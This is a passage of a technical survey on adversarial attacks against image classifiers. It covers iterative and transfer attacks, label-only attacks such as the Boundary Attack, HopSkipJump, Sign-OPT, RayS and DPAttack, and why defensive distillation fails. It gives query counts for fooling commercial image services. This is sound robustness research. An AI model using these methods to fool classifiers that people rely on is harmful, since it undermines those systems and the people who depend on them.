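The higher error rate under the targeted attack is surprising, because any wrong label counts as a success for the basic attack, while the targeted attack has to produce the label that seems hardest to reach. The 98.2 per cent error rate at ε = 8 shows that nearly every image either could be changed to get a wrong label within the budget or was already misclassified, so the basic attack must have missed many of these images.

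The gradient of the cross-entropy suggests a reason. If pᵢ is the probability of class i and zᵢ its logit, then

$$\nabla_x J(x, y) = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

When the network is almost certain of the true class, every pᵢ in this sum is close to zero, and so is the gradient. As Croce and Hein point out, a computer may round it to exactly zero, and then the basic variant can't move. The least-likely-class variant follows

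$$-\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL}) = \sum_{i \ne LL} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_{LL} - \nabla_x z_i)$$

This sum includes the true class, whose probability is close to 1, so the signal is strong from the first step. According to *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), the signal in a targeted attack fades after several steps, when the other classes have lost almost all their probability to the target, by which point the label is already wrong.

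One detail of the 2016 results fits this account. At ε = 8, the network misclassified 73.6 per cent of the images altered by the basic variant, and for 69.8 per cent the true class was not even among its top five guesses. The attack therefore tended to succeed by a wide margin or not at all, as one would expect if it made no progress on some images.

But this explanation is untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. As with FGSM, a tiny gradient weakens the attack only if it becomes zero. Inception v3 was also usually trained with label smoothing, which discourages probabilities very close to 1.

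An argument in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) may provide another explanation. If a model with 1,000 classes gives them all almost equal probability for an image, the loss is about 6.9, even if the true class is slightly ahead. If one wrong class narrowly beats the true one and the rest have no probability, the loss is only about 0.7. An attack that maximises the loss would therefore select the first image, which the model still classifies correctly.

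Neither mechanism limits the basic variant's success rate in general. Dong and colleagues later reached 100 per cent with it on Inception v3, and Wang and colleagues reached 99.6 per cent on ResNet-50. The 74 per cent in the 2016 experiment probably reflects something particular to its network or code.

### Transfer to a second model

The strongest attack on one network may be the weakest on another. Kurakin and colleagues also ran both iterative variants in their FGSM transfer test between two copies of Inception v3, at ε = 16:

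| Attack | Error on first copy | Error on second copy | Successes on the first that also fooled the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM and the basic variant do equally well when the attacker sends every image to the second network, but FGSM does better by ten points when the attacker first discards the images that failed on the first network. The least-likely-class variant is far behind on both measures, and much of its 32 per cent must come from images that the second network gets wrong anyway. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit, meaning that they exploit details of one network's weights that another doesn't share.

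Printing the images and photographing them with a phone had a similar effect. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on least-likely-class images at 1 per cent for the digital files and 60 per cent for the photographs. For FGSM images, accuracy was about 36 per cent in both cases. Each figure comes from only about a hundred images, but the gap is wide.

The rule that one step transfers better has exceptions. Dong and colleagues tested twelve pairs of different undefended networks, and the plain iterative method did better than FGSM in two of them. From Inception v4 to Inception v3, for example, it fooled the second network on 35.8 per cent of images against 32.7. They then added momentum, a running sum of past gradients:

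$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t, y)\|_1}$$

The attack steps along the sign of this sum, and μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. Directions that recur across gradients build up, while a direction that appears in only one soon loses its influence. With momentum, the success rate of attacks transferred from Inception v4 to Inception v3 rose to 65.6 per cent. The momentum version beat FGSM on all twelve pairs of networks and fooled the source networks about as often as the plain iterative method.

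In 2026 FGSM still transfers better than the plain iterative method, much as it did in 2016. Wang and colleagues made adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on twelve other targets, including defended ones. FGSM did better than the plain iterative method on every target, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. On VGG-16, FGSM fooled the network on 54.6 per cent of images, the plain iterative method on 36.5 per cent and the momentum version on 57.9 per cent. Repetition itself doesn't prevent transfer, however, because the newest iterative attacks are far ahead of all three. One of them, OPS, computes its gradients under many random transformations and small random perturbations. It fooled VGG-16 on 98.8 per cent of images. On a vision transformer, a very different kind of network, it succeeded on 90.6 per cent, compared with 11.9 per cent for FGSM.

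Tao and colleagues attribute part of the overfitting to the fixed step size. When they transferred attacks from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, the plain iterative method did best with two steps, at 37.1 per cent, and fell to 15.5 per cent with twenty. Shrinking the steps raised the momentum version's success rate from 36.3 to 41.3 per cent. However, AutoAttack, which includes attacks that shrink their steps, transferred even less well than the plain iterative method in the same comparison, at 13.9 per cent against 18.5. Shrinking the steps may help, but it doesn't seem to eliminate overfitting by itself.

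High transfer rates also depend on a weak target. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that the success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fell from 87.39 to 2.17 per cent against an adversarially trained model. When the source model was also robust, success rates rose by 6.49 points on average across the attacks and targets tested.

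## Attacks that use only the label

FGSM and the iterative method both need a gradient, either from the target or from a substitute model. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs neither a gradient nor a substitute model. It starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves toward the original image. Each query reveals only which side of the decision boundary one image lies on.

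### The Boundary Attack

If any wrong label will do, the attacker starts by drawing every pixel value at random until the model gives a label other than the true one. To get a particular wrong label, the attacker starts from a real image of that class. The attack then repeats two moves. It takes a random step sideways that keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and queries again. It keeps the new image if that label is also wrong, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

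In the two-pixel model the original is (0.6, 0.3) and the margin is 3a − 4b. Suppose the attack starts at (0.1, 0.3), where the margin is −0.9 and the distance to the original is 0.5. Steps straight towards the original succeed until (0.4, 0.3), which is on the boundary at a distance of 0.2. The next inward step would restore the correct label, so the attack has to move sideways, along the circle of radius 0.2 around the original. Moving down the circle to (0.408, 0.244) gives a margin of about 0.25, and the attack rejects the step. Moving up to (0.408, 0.356) gives −0.2, so the label is still wrong and there is now room to move inwards. Shortening the distance by 10 per cent leads to (0.427, 0.350), where the margin is −0.12. Shortening it by 30 per cent would have raised the margin to 0.04 and restored the correct label.

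Repeating this moves the image along the boundary towards (0.528, 0.396), the mislabelled point closest to the original, at a distance of 0.12. At that point the circle only touches the boundary, so every sideways step ends among correctly labelled points and the attack can make no more progress.

Both step lengths are fractions of the current distance, and the attack adjusts them as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of all random sideways steps should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the sideways step when far fewer do and lengthens it when about half or more do. It also shortens the inward step when too many inward steps fail and lengthens it when most succeed. The attack has converged when the inward step is almost zero.

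A two-pixel image has only two sideways directions, and one of them helps. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a random direction typically has about 1.8 per cent of its length (1/√3072) along any one useful direction, so the attack still works but needs many steps.

### Results on undefended models

Brendel and colleagues compared the attack with FGSM and two stronger gradient-based attacks. DeepFool repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest estimated boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for a small change that gives a wrong label, using many gradient steps from several starting points. The scores below are median squared L2 distances divided by the number of pixel values, in millionths, so a lower score means a smaller change. The last row gives the square root of a ratio of scores, so it compares distances rather than squared distances.

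| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 (ImageNet) | ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | Inception v3 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |
| FGSM distance ÷ Boundary Attack distance | 3.4 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 3.9 |

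The Boundary Attack had the smallest typical distance from the original image on CIFAR-10, by a narrow margin, and the second smallest everywhere else. Its typical distance was never more than 28 per cent above that of the best gradient-based attack. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong label, its distances were 5 to 32 per cent longer than Carlini–Wagner's. An attacker who sees only labels can evidently get about as close to the original as one who uses gradients.

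The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM limits the largest change to any pixel and the table scores it by L2 distance. For a linear model with n pixel values, weights w and margin m, FGSM must move every value by m/‖w‖₁ to reach the boundary, which is an L2 distance of √n·m/‖w‖₁. The shortest L2 distance is m/‖w‖₂. FGSM's penalty is therefore

$$\frac{\sqrt{n}\,m/\|w\|_1}{m/\|w\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\|w\|_2}{\|w\|_1}$$

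In the toy model this is √2 × 5/7 ≈ 1.01. It is exactly 1 when all weights have the same size, and about 1.25 when they follow a normal distribution. The measured gaps of 1.9 to 3.9 are well above these values.

A larger penalty is possible if a few weights dominate. When a share f of the weights are equally large and the rest are tiny but not zero, the penalty is about 1/√f. To explain the whole gap this way, f would have to be about 22 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on Inception v3. Some concentration is likely. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which correct signs for the largest 20 to 30 per cent of gradient components were enough for success rates above 70 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from FGSM's reliance on a single gradient, but the table can't separate the two causes.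 Brendel and colleagues may also have run a different attack, since their printed formula for FGSM leaves out the sign. If their program followed the gradient itself rather than its sign, the choice of norm would explain none of the gap.

The paper mentions the iterative sign method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, but the table doesn't include it. The results therefore don't show whether the Boundary Attack does better or worse than that method.

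Attacking without gradients takes more computation. Averaged over 20 images on ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, Carlini–Wagner 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack 1.2 million forward passes. At 1,800 requests a minute, the limit that Chen and colleagues quoted for Google's image service in 2019, running the Boundary Attack to convergence on one image would take about 11 hours. In one example, though, about 10,000 queries were enough to turn a picture of a Dalmatian into what people would clearly call a cat, while the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

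Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the name each model returned. A few images needed changes as small as those on ImageNet, with scores around 10⁻⁷. Most had scores between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², which puts them at least 100 times as far from the original images, and some of those showed slight visible noise.

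### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards a step that restores the correct label, even though that label shows that the boundary lies in that direction. HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, uses both correct and incorrect labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

From a point x on the boundary, the attacker draws B random directions u of length 1 and queries the model a short distance δ along each. Let φ be +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The estimate is

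$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

The attack adds up the directions after reversing those that lead to the right label. If the boundary is flat, every term in the sum then points at least slightly towards the mislabelled side. The parts that run along the boundary point in all directions and tend to cancel.

At (0.4, 0.3) in the toy model, for example, the attacker might try a small step each way along each pixel. Lowering a or raising b gives the wrong label, and the opposite steps give the right one. The average is (−0.5, +0.5), about 8 degrees from the true normal, (−0.6, +0.8). The labels show which way each pixel should move but not that b matters more than a. Using enough random directions recovers that too.

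An image has so many values that the estimate is always rough. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for a closely related estimate. With q perpendicular directions in n dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)\right)$$

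For a CIFAR-10 image and 100 queries, that gives a typical cosine of 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. This is a poor estimate, but better than a single random direction, which has a typical cosine of 0.018. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) also finds such estimates inaccurate because there are far fewer queries than dimensions. It suggests that they work anyway because they point into a large region that the model labels wrongly.

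Each round of HopSkipJump has three stages. First, a binary search between the current mislabelled image and the original finds the boundary by repeatedly testing the midpoint and keeping the half where the label changes. This takes about 18 queries for CIFAR-10 at the precision Chen and colleagues chose. The attack then estimates the normal to the boundary, using 100√t queries in round t. Finally, it steps along this estimate, away from the correctly labelled side. It first tries a step equal to the current distance to the original divided by √t, and halves the step until the resulting image is mislabelled.

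With an exact normal, the toy example converges quickly. A step of 0.2 from (0.4, 0.3) leads to (0.28, 0.46). The binary search back towards the original then stops at (0.48, 0.36), 0.134 away from it. Another round reduces the distance to 0.125, close to the minimum of 0.12.

The L∞ version replaces the estimated normal with its sign, as FGSM does with the gradient, and clips each pixel instead of moving in a straight line towards the original image.

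Chen and colleagues gave every attack the same number of queries. These are the median L2 distances when any wrong label counts:

| Test images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet) | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
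| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

After 20,000 queries on MNIST, the Boundary Attack's images were almost as close to the originals as HopSkipJump's, but on ImageNet they were still three times as far away. Making the model predict a particular class is much harder. In that setting, HopSkipJump's median distance after 20,000 queries on ImageNet was 10.95 and the Boundary Attack's was 40.92.

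Chen and colleagues also compare HopSkipJump with the iterative sign method, a comparison that was missing in 2017. On CIFAR-10, the iterative method reached an average L∞ distance of 0.014 when aimed at a chosen class, and HopSkipJump reached a comparable distance with 5,000 to 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, the iterative method reached 0.01. HopSkipJump matched this with 10,000 to 15,000 queries when any wrong label counted, which is an easier task, but it did not match the iterative method within 25,000 queries when aimed at a chosen class.

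### The smoothness assumptions

A proof that HopSkipJump approaches a solution needs assumptions about the model. Chen and colleagues write S for the highest wrong-class probability minus the true class's probability, so S is zero on the boundary. They assume that the gradient of S changes gradually, at a rate of at most L per unit of distance, and that it doesn't vanish anywhere on the boundary. The average estimate then makes an angle with the true normal whose cosine is at least

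$$1 - \frac{9L^2\delta^2 n^2}{8\|\nabla S\|_2^2}$$

The bound approaches 1 as δ shrinks. But a binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, and if δ is smaller than the remaining error, nearly all queries return the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore set δ to the current distance divided by n.

The convergence theorem covers two-class models and an attacker who knows the exact normal to the boundary. In that setting, the image approaches a point where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. This point may be only a local minimum, closer to the original than its neighbours but not the closest of all. The theorem also requires steps that shrink a little faster than the 1/√t rate the program uses.

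These assumptions involve probabilities that the attacker never sees. Multiplying S by ten also multiplies L and the gradient by ten, so the bound stays the same. More generally, the attack depends only on the sign of S, so the bound applies if the boundary is smooth enough that some function with the same sign as S everywhere meets the conditions.

The rippled toy model shows how smoothness depends on scale. Its margin is 3a − 4b + 0.05 sin(100(b − 0.3)), and (0.4, 0.3) is still on the boundary. A query 0.01 above that point, at (0.4, 0.31), gets the right label, with a margin of about 0.002, so the attacker would wrongly conclude that raising b doesn't help. A query 0.1 above the point gets the wrong label, which shows that raising b does help. An attacker who sees only labels can ignore the ripple by choosing the more distant query, but FGSM can't, because it uses the slope at a single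 point.

### Searching over directions

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) introduced OPT, an attack that keeps the original image fixed and searches for the direction with the shortest distance to a mislabelled point. For a direction θ, g(θ) is the distance from the original to the first mislabelled point along that ray. The attacker can measure g with labels alone, by moving outwards until the label changes and then narrowing down the point of change with a binary search.

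The value of g usually changes gradually as the direction turns, whereas a label can only flip. In the toy model, g is 0.2 in the direction (−1, 0), 0.15 in the direction (−0.96, 0.28) and 0.12 in the best direction, (−0.6, 0.8). The attacker can therefore minimise g by standard methods that need only its values. OPT turns the ray slightly in 20 random directions, measures how much g changes each time, and combines the results into an estimated gradient of g.

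This is the gradient of the distance, so the classifier doesn't need to have one. Cheng and colleagues used OPT on gradient-boosted decision trees, which split the input space into regions with constant scores. FGSM can't attack these models because their scores have no usable gradient. OPT needed fewer than 30,000 queries to find changes too small to notice.

Measuring g takes many queries. On ImageNet, OPT reached an average L2 distance of 4.71 after about 127,000 queries and 3.11 after 237,000. The Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,000 and 3.77 after 261,000. Carlini–Wagner, which uses gradients, reached 1.94. But when Chen and colleagues ran OPT and the Boundary Attack on ImageNet with 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack did better, with a median distance of 2.71 compared with 5.26 for OPT.

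In *Sign-OPT*, Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) noticed that the attacker can learn from a single query whether g rises or falls. The attacker turns the ray slightly and tests the point at the old distance along the new ray. If the model mislabels it, the new ray reaches the boundary sooner. In the toy model, turning from (−1, 0) to (−0.96, 0.28) at the old distance of 0.2 means testing (0.408, 0.356). The Boundary Attack made the same query with its sideways step, but Sign-OPT adds up many random turns, reversing those that lengthen the distance, much as HopSkipJump does with its probes. Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than the earlier attacks. Its convergence proof assumes that g is smooth and has a bounded gradient.

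RayS, an attack from 2020, simplifies the search under an L∞ budget by considering only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. It starts with every pixel going up and flips the signs of large blocks of pixels, then of progressively smaller ones, keeping each flip that shortens the distance to the boundary. In the toy model, it starts with (+1, +1). Flipping the first sign, for a, gives (−1, +1), which is FGSM's direction, and the L∞ distance to the boundary in that direction is 0.086.

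Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of search approximates the sign of the loss gradient, though their guarantee weakens with each poor choice of block. RayS can still move in a different direction from FGSM. On the rippled model, the sign of the gradient at the original image is (−1, −1), and no point in that direction is mislabelled. RayS compares measured distances, so it would choose (−1, +1), where the boundary is about 0.089 away.

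### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Xu and colleagues compared many of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using an Inception v4 network. Their own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to the search for a direction. It estimates the gradient of g at a point slightly further along the path of past steps. The table lists some of the mean L2 distances.

| Attack | Extra help | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen class, 20,000 queries |
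|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 | 19.52 |
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.23 | 8.79 | 16.28 |
| ARS-OPT | momentum | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| CGBA-H | coarser changes | 15.12 | 4.10 | 11.56 |
| ARS-OPT-S | momentum, coarser changes | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| Prior-OPT | two substitute models | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 |
| PARS-OPT | momentum, two substitute models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |

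A mean distance of 3.05 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. The largest reductions in distance at 2,000 queries came from outside information about which directions are promising. Momentum on its own made little difference when any wrong label counted as success, with ARS-OPT doing slightly better than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries and slightly worse after 10,000. Momentum helped more on a second network, a Swin Transformer, where the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. It also helped when the attack aimed at a chosen class.

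ARS-OPT-S draws its random directions in a space of 56 by 56 colour pixels, so it searches 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203. By the formula for the cosine, the same number of queries then gives an estimate about five times as well aligned with the part of the true direction that such coarse changes can represent. CGBA-H, from 2023, also works in a smaller space. It searches along a semicircle, which is certain to cross the boundary even where the boundary curves sharply.

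Prior-OPT, from *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), combines a transfer attack with a label-only one by taking likely directions from the gradients of substitute models and testing them with queries to the target. The substitutes helped most in the early queries. After 20,000 queries in attacks aimed at a chosen class, Prior-OPT's images were further from the originals than those of Sign-OPT, which uses no substitute.

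Liu and colleagues saved queries by choosing a better starting direction. Their attack, DPAttack, builds this direction from the coarse and fine patterns in the original image, without querying the model. For a ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting direction. With perturbations limited to 0.05, DPAttack fooled the network on 55 per cent of images with at most 50 queries and on 97.5 per cent with 1,000. The figures for RayS were 16.5 and 89.5 per cent. On four commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack succeeded on 75 to 100 per cent of images, and successful attacks took a median of 21 to 23 queries.

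DPAttack's 20 queries and the 1.2 million used by Brendel and colleagues are not directly comparable, because DPAttack stops as soon as it is within the perturbation budget, whereas Brendel and colleagues ran their attack until it converged. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4, while HopSkipJump reached an L2 distance of 0.84 on such images with 20,000 queries.

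Results for the older attacks also vary from paper to paper. In tests by Liu and colleagues, HopSkipJump fooled the ResNet-50 on only 21 per cent of images after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had reported a median L∞ distance of 0.017 after the same number of queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so the distances for more than half of their images were well below 0.05. Different settings may explain this, but the variation is a reason for some caution about a new attack's lead over an old one.

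*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that searches the codes of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images into short codes and rebuild them. The attack changes an image's code, rebuilds the image from both the old and the new code, and adds the difference between the two rebuilt images to the original, which cancels most of the autoencoder's own errors. After 5,000 queries, the altered images scored above 0.99 on SSIM, a measure of similarity on which identical images score 1.

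Khine and colleagues also argue that taking differences raises the number of dimensions available to the attack from k to 2k. But their theorem gives 2k only as an upper limit, for differences between *any* two rebuilt images. For a given original, one of the two images is fixed, so the differences still have at most k dimensions.

### Same labels, same attack

These attacks use only the labels that the target model returns. So if two models give the same label to every input, an attack that uses the same random draws behaves identically on both.

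If two models give every image the same label, a label-only attack runs identically on both, provided the original image, the starting image and the random draws are the same. These determine the first query, so both models receive the same image and return the same label. Each later query depends only on these inputs and the labels returned so far, so it is also the same in both runs. The two runs therefore use the same number of queries and finish at the same distance from the original image. This also holds for an attack that uses substitute models, as long as the substitutes are the same.

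The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and RayS use only the predicted label, so replacing every probability by 0 or 1 would not change their results, although it would leave a gradient-based attack with no gradient to follow. Brendel and colleagues used this property when they tested distilled networks, whose loss is almost flat. If the same label-only attack with the same random draws gives different results on two models, the models must have labelled at least one queried image differently.

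Two models that give the same labels on a test set can still respond differently to label-only attacks, because these attacks send most of their queries close to the boundary, where natural images are rare. In the example based on Tanay and Griffin's explanation, the margins 3a − 1.2 and 3a − 40b + 10.8 give the same labels to all natural images, where b = 0.3. Starting from (0.6, 0.3), a successful L2 attack would end 0.2 away on the first model and 0.015 away on the second.

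Despite this invariance, label-only attacks are imperfect measures because their results depend on the boundary's shape as well as its position. A boundary with several hollows has several local minima, and Brendel and colleagues found that ten runs on one image ended in two different places, though at similar distances from the original image.

The starting point matters most when the attacker wants a particular class. For ImageNet, *GuidedRay* reports that a direction taken from an image of the target class reached that class 10 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a direction taken from an image of another class. RayS, which uses no image of the target class, never succeeded in 5,000 queries at an L∞ budget of 0.2. GuidedRay succeeded on 40 per cent of images when given one example of the target class and 77 per cent when given thirty.

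The labels must also be consistent. If a model can label the same image differently from one query to the next, one misleading label can send a binary search into the wrong half of its range.

Finally, the result depends on the number of queries allowed. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, the Boundary Attack's median distance on the same network was ten times as large after 1,000 queries as after 20,000.

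## Models whose loss becomes flat

A label-only attack runs the same way on any two models that give the same labels. FGSM and its iterative form follow the gradient of the loss, and that gradient can disappear while every label stays the same. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Researchers now use it for any model whose gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist close to the original inputs.

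Gradients can become useless in several ways. They may point in the wrong direction, as they do in the rippled toy model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) illustrates this case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also lists gradients that vary at random and gradients that shrink or explode in very deep computations. The simplest case is a model so confident in its answer that the loss is flat around the image.

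### How a gradient becomes exactly zero

Suppose a designer multiplies the toy model's logits by 1,000. The margin becomes 3000a − 4000b, which is 600 at (0.6, 0.3). With two classes, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla J = -p_{\text{wrong}}\,(3000, -4000), \qquad p_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{600}} \approx e^{-600} \approx 2.7\times 10^{-261}$$

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The wrong class's probability is too small to represent, so the computer stores it as zero and the gradient is exactly (0, 0). Neither FGSM nor the iterative method can then leave the original image. A random start rarely helps, because only about 4 per cent of the points within ε = 0.1 are close enough to the boundary for the computed gradient to be nonzero.

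The decision boundary has not moved, so the model still misclassifies (0.5, 0.4) and the Boundary Attack works as before. An attack that relies on the model's probabilities does badly, though, because they are 1 and 0 both before and after a small change to a pixel.

A white-box attacker can recover the gradient by using 64-bit arithmetic, where the smallest positive number is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴ and e⁻⁶⁰⁰ no longer rounds to zero. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs, so it reaches (0.5, 0.4) as usual. This works only if the program computes the gradient from the wrong class's probability. Many programs instead subtract 1 from the true class's probability, which even 64-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1 here. The sign for a is then lost, so FGSM changes only b and reaches (0.6, 0.4), where the margin is still 200. 64-bit arithmetic also has a limit, and multiplying the original logits by 10,000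 would make the whole gradient zero again.

Changing the loss is more reliable. If the attacker divides both logits by 1,000 before applying the softmax, the loss gradient is (−1.06, 1.42), as in the original model. The attacker can also skip the softmax and lower the margin directly, since the margin's gradient is (3000, −4000) at every input, however confident the model is.

### Defensive distillation

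The best-known defence with this property is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A higher temperature brings the probabilities closer together. The defender first trains a network, called the teacher, at a high temperature such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. For a picture of a 7, these might be 80 per cent for "7" and 20 per cent for "1". A second network of the same design, the student, then learns to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature. Before using the student, the defender sets its temperature back to 1. The teacher's softer labels were meant to keep the student from overfitting the training images.

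Most of the apparent protection comes from the change of temperature. During training, the softmax divides the student's logits by T, so the student needs logits about T times larger to give confident answers. At test time the temperature is 1, so the logits are no longer scaled down. A student trained at T = 1,000 with a margin of 0.6 after the division has a raw margin of 600, as in the scaled toy model. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the sum of the absolute values of an MNIST network's logits averaged 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at T = 100.

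Early results for defensive distillation looked excellent. Papernot and colleagues reduced the success rate of an attack that changes only a few pixels from 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent on one network, and reported gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so an extra margin of about 69 is enough to produce that factor. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then tested FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.3 in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. The attack succeeded on 88 per cent of images against the ordinary network and on less than 1.5 per cent against a student trained at T = 100.

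### The Boundary Attack on distilled networks

Brendel and colleagues attacked two distilled networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. FGSM failed on both. For the Boundary Attack, which used only the predicted label, the median squared L2 distance per pixel value rose with distillation from 3.6 × 10⁻³ to 4.2 × 10⁻³ on MNIST and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10. They called the perturbations "fairly similar" in size and concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness.

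That description fits MNIST reasonably well, where the typical distance rose by 8 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the distance rose by a factor of 1.5 (2.3 for the squared distance). Distillation trains a new network, whereas the toy example only rescales an old one, so the student's boundary may actually have been further from the images. With only one network of each kind, however, the difference could also come from random variation between training runs.

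When the gradient is zero, FGSM fails at every ε. A boundary 1.5 times as far away can't explain this failure. The experimenters increased ε to find a value at which the attack succeeded, so a more distant boundary should only have led to a larger ε.

The test did not include an iterative sign attack. One that followed the usual cross-entropy loss would presumably have stalled as well, because its first step would have been zero. The comparison therefore shows that a label-only attack succeeded where the gradient of that loss was too flat to use. It doesn't show that all gradient-based attacks fail on distilled networks, and Carlini and Wagner had already found some that succeed.

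### Attacks on the logits

The attack in the original distillation paper looks for the pixels that most increase a chosen wrong class relative to the others. Carlini and Wagner found that its two versions failed on distilled networks for different reasons. Gradients vanished in the version based on probabilities, while the version based on logits had usable gradients but weighted every class equally. If a class's logit rises from −100 to −90, its probability is still practically zero, yet this version gave the change as much weight as one that affected the output. Distillation makes this error worse by enlarging the logits.

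Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by dividing the logits by T and then using the resulting probabilities, along with two smaller changes. At T = 100, it produced the chosen wrong digit on 96.4 per cent of images, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86 per cent of images, changing 45 pixels on average. They had tuned the attack for distilled networks, so the ordinary network wasn't necessarily safer, but the distilled one had no advantage.

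Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced the Carlini–Wagner attack. For a target class t, it minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

This function is positive until the target class has the highest logit. It contains no softmax, so large logits don't flatten it. The attack succeeded on every image tested against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, whether the change to the image was measured by the L2 norm, the L∞ norm or the number of changed pixels.

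Cross-entropy can be a poor loss for an attack to optimize even without distillation. On ordinary networks, its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, roughly half a million times larger. An attack that balances the loss against distance, with weight c on the loss, therefore needs a huge c to start moving, but that c is far too large a few steps later.

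The table compares L2 distances on ordinary and distilled networks. The first two rows give medians converted from Brendel and colleagues' scores. The last row gives means for the wrong class that was easiest to reach, so distances are best compared within a row.

| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | fails | 0.28 | fails |
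| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

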